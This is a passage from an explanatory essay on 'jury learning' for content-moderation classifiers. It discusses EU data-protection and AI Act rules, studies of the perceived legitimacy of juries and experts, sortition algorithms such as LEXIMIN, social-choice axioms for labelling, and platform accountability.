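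The obvious exception for paid reviewers is explicit consent. Consent must be free, which is doubtful if someone who declines to answer a question about their identity loses the work, so a careful project would make the question optional and pay the same either way. Reviewers can also withdraw their consent, and it is unclear what a developer must then do with a model that can still predict a former reviewer's votes. According to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR still had to go through the legislative process in July 2026.

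Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage how they collect and label data, look for biases that could harm people, and use data that represents the people on whom the system will be used. This last duty concerns the people the data describes, and it doesn't require reviewers to resemble them. Still, a provider would struggle to check labels for bias without considering who supplied them.

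*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications, and until 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, which include many medical devices. For Annex I products, the Commission may limit duties that other EU product law already covers. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt from Article 10 unless their design later changes significantly.

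Annex III doesn't list comment moderation, so an ordinary toxicity filter falls outside Article 10. A classifier that reads medical scans may well fall under Article 10. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Researchers must still follow data-protection law.

The same regulation added Article 4a, which already applies. It allows providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It gives other developers and users of AI the same permission but does not require them to look for bias. While lawmakers were debating the text, the EU's data-protection bodies asked them to keep the "strictly necessary" condition, according to the National Law Review.

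The permission in Article 4a would suit an audit but fits jury learning poorly. In an audit, a developer could record reviewers' ethnicity, compare the groups' labels, correct any bias and delete the records, provided that no other data, including anonymised data, would be enough. But Article 4a forbids passing the data to other parties, so a developer could not publish reviewers' traits alongside their judgments. The developer must also delete the data once the bias is corrected, while a jury tool needs the traits for as long as anyone wants to compose a new jury. It is also unsettled whether choosing reviewers by ethnicity counts as correcting bias. A developer who wants to keep such a tool running in Europe would probably have to rely on the reviewers' consent.

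## Who should choose the reviewers, and do people accept the result?

Even where the law lets a developer choose a jury, users can ask why the developer should choose it. A jury has perceived legitimacy if people accept its decisions, and justified authority if they have good reason to accept them. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) studied perceived legitimacy because an institution that has it can make unpopular decisions without losing people's cooperation. Their example is the US Supreme Court, which settled a disputed presidential election without measurable damage to its standing.

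Surveys can measure whether people accept a decision, but not whether those who made it had the authority to do so. People might accept a site's decisions because it advertises a jury, even if it ignores the jury's votes. They might also reject the decisions of a carefully chosen jury because it protected an unpopular group.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes two arguments for giving the public authority over AI systems. The first is that the public makes better decisions. This argument usually relies on Condorcet's theorem, so its supporters have to show that the theorem's conditions hold and that experts couldn't deliver the same benefits. The second is that people are owed a say whether or not they decide well. Neither argument guarantees a good rule. *Position* (2026) points out that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms,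 and that a system "aligned to aggregate preference" in practice follows the preferences of whichever people the labelling budget happened to cover.

### Developers, moderators and affected people

Letting the developer choose the reviewers is cheapest, since the developer already has the data and the model. But it has a stake in the verdicts, because it can lose users by removing comments and advertisers by leaving them up.

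A community's moderators know its members better than outsiders do, but they usually have to rely on models or datasets that outsiders built, according to Stanford HAI. Jury learning lets moderators choose the jury themselves. But they may not resemble their members. All 18 moderators who tried the system were under 35, and 12 were White. Members who already dislike how the moderators run a forum would gain nothing from letting those moderators pick the jury too.

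People affected by a classifier could also negotiate over who sits on its jury, as the two sides do in an American trial. Gordon and colleagues cite WeBuildAI, a project in which each stakeholder built a model of their own beliefs and each model cast one vote. But negotiation only helps people who are invited to take part. An advocacy group can speak for some targets of abuse, while others have no organisation to represent them. The site would also have to decide whether people whose comments it removed are an affected party.

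Bachmann and colleagues do not specify who the stakeholders are. They recommend deciding democratically how much weight each group gets, for instance through a council advised by experts, though someone would still have to choose the council.

### Drawing a panel by lot

Organisers of citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people discuss a policy and make recommendations, choose members by lottery, which stops anyone from picking them for their likely verdicts. But the people who volunteer are rarely a cross-section of the public, so organisers also set quotas, such as equal numbers of men and women. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) counts more than 40 organisations running such assemblies in over 25 countries.

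Quotas make volunteers' chances of being chosen unequal. Suppose a two-person panel needs one man and one woman, one of them under 40 and the other older. The volunteers are one younger man, two older women, three older men and three younger women. The younger man can serve only with one of the two older women, which gives two possible panels. Each of the three older men can serve only with one of the three younger women, which gives nine.

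In 2021 Flanigan and colleagues published an algorithm for such cases, called LEXIMIN. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) explain in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* that it considers every lottery over the panels that meet the quotas. It picks the one that makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Here, if the younger man serves with probability q, each older woman has a chance of q/2, and the other six volunteers each have a chance of (1 − q)/3. The lowest chance is highest when the last two are equal, at q = 0.4.

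| Volunteer | Each of the 11 panels equally likely | LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|
| The younger man | 18% | 40% |
| Each older woman | 9% | 20% |
| Each older man | 27% | 20% |
| Each younger woman | 27% | 20% |

With no quotas, everyone would have a 22% chance. LEXIMIN gets eight of the nine people close to that, but it doubles the younger man's chance because the older women can't serve without him. It raises the lowest chances as far as the quotas allow, but this can widen the gap between the highest and lowest, which grows from 18 points to 20 in this example. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) notes that the algorithms in use measure equality differently, and proposes making all allowed panels equally likely instead. Organisers would get the same result by drawing panels at random until one met the quotas, and this approach is easier to explain to the people who weren't chosen.

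LEXIMIN is also vulnerable to lying. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports that volunteers can sometimes guarantee themselves a seat by misstating their traits. Suppose a panel of two must have one man and one woman, one of them under 40 and the other older. The pool has 20 older women, three older men, three younger women and no younger man, so each older man has a one-in-three chance of selection. If one of them claims to be under 40, he becomes the only man who can be paired with the 20 older women, and his chance rises to 87%. Labelling projects face the same risk, because reviewers usually report their own traits and may be paid to serve.

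Quotas on single traits also don't ensure that combinations of those traits are represented. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) gives the example of young women, who can be missing from a panel that has the right number of women and the right number of young people. A quota for each combination would prevent this, but a panel has too few seats to cover many combinations.

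Sana and colleagues used LEXIMIN to select the people whose preferences train chatbots. They drew a panel of 145 from the raters in PRISM, a public dataset. The panel matched US adults on seven traits, including religion and education, to within a tenth of each target proportion. They trained one set of language models only on the panel's preferences. They trained another set on everyone's preferences, weighting each rater by their chance of selection. They then tested how well the models followed 75 principles that a representative American panel had helped write. The panel-trained models ranked first under six ways of combining the rankings, and the weighted models beat the unweighted ones.

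The panel's lead over the weighted models is odd, because the two methods have the same training target on average:

expected panel loss = sum over raters of (chance of selection × rater's average loss) ÷ panel size

The researchers drew only one panel for their main results, so its lead may be partly due to luck. The panel included raters from several countries because the quotas covered traits such as age and religion but not residence. A lottery removes the temptation to handpick jurors, but whoever defines the pool and the quotas still has a lot of influence.

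### Labelling as an election

Bachmann and colleagues treat labelling as a social choice problem, with reviewers as voters and possible labels as candidates. This approach provides precise tests, called axioms, that researchers have long applied to voting rules.

Anonymity requires a rule to treat all reviewers alike. Majority vote meets this requirement, but Dawid–Skene does not, because it weights reviewers by their estimated accuracy. A jury that reserves seats for a small group also violates anonymity. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity is always desirable, since a system may affect some people much more than others.

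Under proportionality, a group making up a fifth of the stakeholders should influence at least a fifth of the decisions. If such a group disagreed with everyone else about 1,000 comments, it would get its way on none of them under majority vote and on about 200 under proportionality. A site would still need a defensible way to pick the 200, or it would treat similar comments differently for no reason its users could see. It could ask the group which comments matter most to them, but members might exaggerate how much they care.

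Under the participation axiom, nobody should get a worse result by voting than by staying away. The Community Notes formula can fail this test, because a "helpful" rating sometimes lowers a note's score. Few systems will satisfy every axiom all the time, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting violations. With a predicted jury, a developer can easily do this by removing each juror in turn, recomputing the verdict, and counting how often that juror would have preferred the new verdict.

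Social choice can also help set thresholds. Suppose five representatives of a community propose removing comments that score above 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is 0.54 and the median is 0.5. If the last person exaggerates by proposing 1.0, the average rises to 0.56 but the median stays at 0.5, which is why Bachmann and colleagues recommend medians for setting numerical limits.

The paper is theoretical and doesn't test a procedure on people. Users could still reject a rule that satisfies every axiom.

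### What people accept

In 2020, Fan and Zhang proposed "digital juries" of platform users and built two versions, one in which jurors voted without seeing each other's votes and one in which they discussed the case. The jurors themselves then assessed the juries. Gordon and colleagues cite the work as evidence that juries can make decisions seem more legitimate, but Pan and colleagues also cite it for users' mistrust of being judged by their peers.

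Pan and colleagues, who include Zhang and one of the creators of jury learning, asked bystanders instead. They showed 93 American Facebook users real posts that people disagreed about sharply. Each participant saw four posts, each with a randomly chosen decision to remove it or leave it up, and read that a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users had made the decision. Participants learned only afterwards that the decisions were invented. They answered five questions about each decision, and their answers gave it a total score between 5 and 25.

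The researchers expected juries to score higher than experts, but experts scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms. Juries' 0.1-point lead over algorithms could easily be chance. When participants compared the four directly, 30% worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% worried that nobody had vetted the jurors properly.

Agreement with the decision affected the score far more than who made the decision. Moving from strong disagreement to strong agreement raised the score by about 7.4 points, four times the largest gap between processes. Agreement mattered about as much for juries as for contractors, so there was no sign that using a jury reduced the effect of disliking the outcome, although 93 people are too few to rule out a modest reduction.

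In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, hypothetical panels that decide whether online content is harmfully misleading. The researchers told all of them to suppose they disagreed with the panel's decision, and showed them no actual posts.

| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
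| 30 people, nationally representative, who pass a news test and discuss | 4.2 |
| 30 people, politically balanced, who pass a news test and discuss | 4.2 |
| Three subject experts, no discussion | 4.2 |
| Three politically balanced people, no test or discussion | 3.6 |
| Three nationally representative people, no test or discussion | 3.4 |
| Three of the site's users, no test or discussion | 3.2 |
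| A computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| The head of the company | 2.8 |
| A coin flip | 2.8 |

Pan and colleagues' result depends partly on the kind of jury people imagine. People rated a jury higher if it was larger, if its members took a test, or if they discussed their decisions, but they rated 3,000 jurors no higher than 30. Republicans rated the best lay juries above experts who discuss their decisions, while Democrats rated the experts higher.

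A jury-learning classifier is hard to place in this table. Its jury can represent the nation or balance the parties, but the jurors never talk, and an algorithm produces the verdict. Discussion raised the experts' rating by only 0.16, so the lack of it may lower the classifier's rating only slightly. If people regard predicted jurors as just another algorithm, they may not rate the classifier any higher for having a balanced panel. Researchers could test this by telling one group of participants that 30 people discussed a case, a second group that the same people voted on it separately, and a third that a model based its predictions on them.

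The survey that accompanied jury learning asked about predicted votes. Gordon and colleagues explained an ordinary classifier and a jury-based one to moderators and asked how legitimate each seemed for a made-up platform. They then replicated the survey with everyday users. The paper leaves the results to a supplement and gives no figures. Participants had also just composed their own jury, which may well have made them think better of the jury-based system.

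*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) comes closest to testing whether predictions can lead people to accept decisions they disagree with. An AI interviewer asked people about their experiences with policy issues, and a display showed predicted support for each policy next to the experiences others had described. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, all of whom faced decisions that went against their preferences, using the display raised perceived legitimacy and trust. But the display combined predictions with personal stories, and the stories may account for most of the effect. A jury tool that shows only seats and votes would not include such stories.

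Discussion has drawbacks too. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, researchers gave jurors new pseudonyms so that the same group could hear a similar case without realising they had met before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion strengthened the majority's initial view. Combining opinions without discussion made decisions less consistent, but a developer who wants to protect a minority's judgment might accept that.

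### User juries on real platforms

Several online platforms have let users judge each other. Pan and colleagues name the online game League of Legends, the Chinese social network Weibo and the American network Parler. *Digital Jurors: Social Media Communal Content Moderation as Civic Participation* (2025) is an interview study of 15 jurors on Weibo and Douyin, a Chinese video app, where jurors vote without seeing each other's votes. In *Unravelling Online Public Jury and Fairness on Digital Platforms*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues describe a user jury with higher stakes. It decides contested claims on a peer-to-peer medical insurance platform, through a process that includes qualifying, deliberating and voting.

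These cases show that large companies can run user juries, but there is less evidence on whether the people who lose accept the verdict. The jurors also chose to take part, so they may be no more representative than crowdworkers. Pan and colleagues also question whether a jury of peers would add much on Parler, because its users' opinions varied too little.

### Publishing, testing and challenging the jury

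Gordon and colleagues propose that organisations publish their jury's composition, offer a public copy of the tool, and let people contest the selection in the spirit of *Batson v. Kentucky*.

Publishing how the jury's seats are divided among groups would tell someone whose post disappeared whether people like them had any voice in the decision. But the verdict also depends on how the jurors' ratings are combined, because three jurors can prevail over the other nine when ratings are averaged, but not under majority vote. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* reports preliminary signs that the voting rule can decide the outcome when jurors differ. A useful disclosure would therefore also include the rule, the threshold and the size of the prediction errors for each group.

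A public copy of the tool would let critics make their complaints more specific. They could object to the site's policy if every plausible jury removes a comment, or to the makeup of the jury if changing two seats flips the verdict. But the tool shows predicted votes, so if the model predicts a group's votes badly, the results would mislead critics too. Abusive users could also use the tool to reword an insult until it passed, which is a reason to limit how many comments each person can test.

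A right to challenge is the strongest of the three safeguards if somebody outside the company decides the challenge and can order a new jury. A new jury would take little work, since a developer can rerun old decisions with different predicted jurors. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that people find a procedure fairer when they can state their case, and that knowing about a right of appeal can help even if they never use it. A company could therefore gain acceptance by offering appeals that never succeed. Publishing how many challenges succeed and how many decisions they change would make this harder to hide.

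### Responsibility for the policy

A company could also use a jury to avoid blame. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a platform might decline to take a position on, say, insults about religion, and then tell angry users that the jury decided. They reply that whoever deploys a classifier remains responsible for what it does.

That reply is right, because the company makes most of the important decisions before any juror votes. It writes the question, defines the pool, picks the rule and the threshold, and decides which comments go to the jury and what happens to those the jury calls toxic. A jury can say that people find a comment insulting, but the jurors haven't decided whether the site should remove insults.

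*Lecture II* (2024) argues that Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, doesn't shift power away from the platform. When Pan and colleagues wrote, the board could recommend policy changes if asked but couldn't set policy. They suggest letting an independent expert panel draft the guidelines and hear appeals in the most controversial cases, which would move some power outside the company.

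A company that keeps the power to set policy should at least publish that policy and name the person who approved the jury, the threshold and the penalty. Users could then hold the company accountable for those choices even when they don't object to the jurors.
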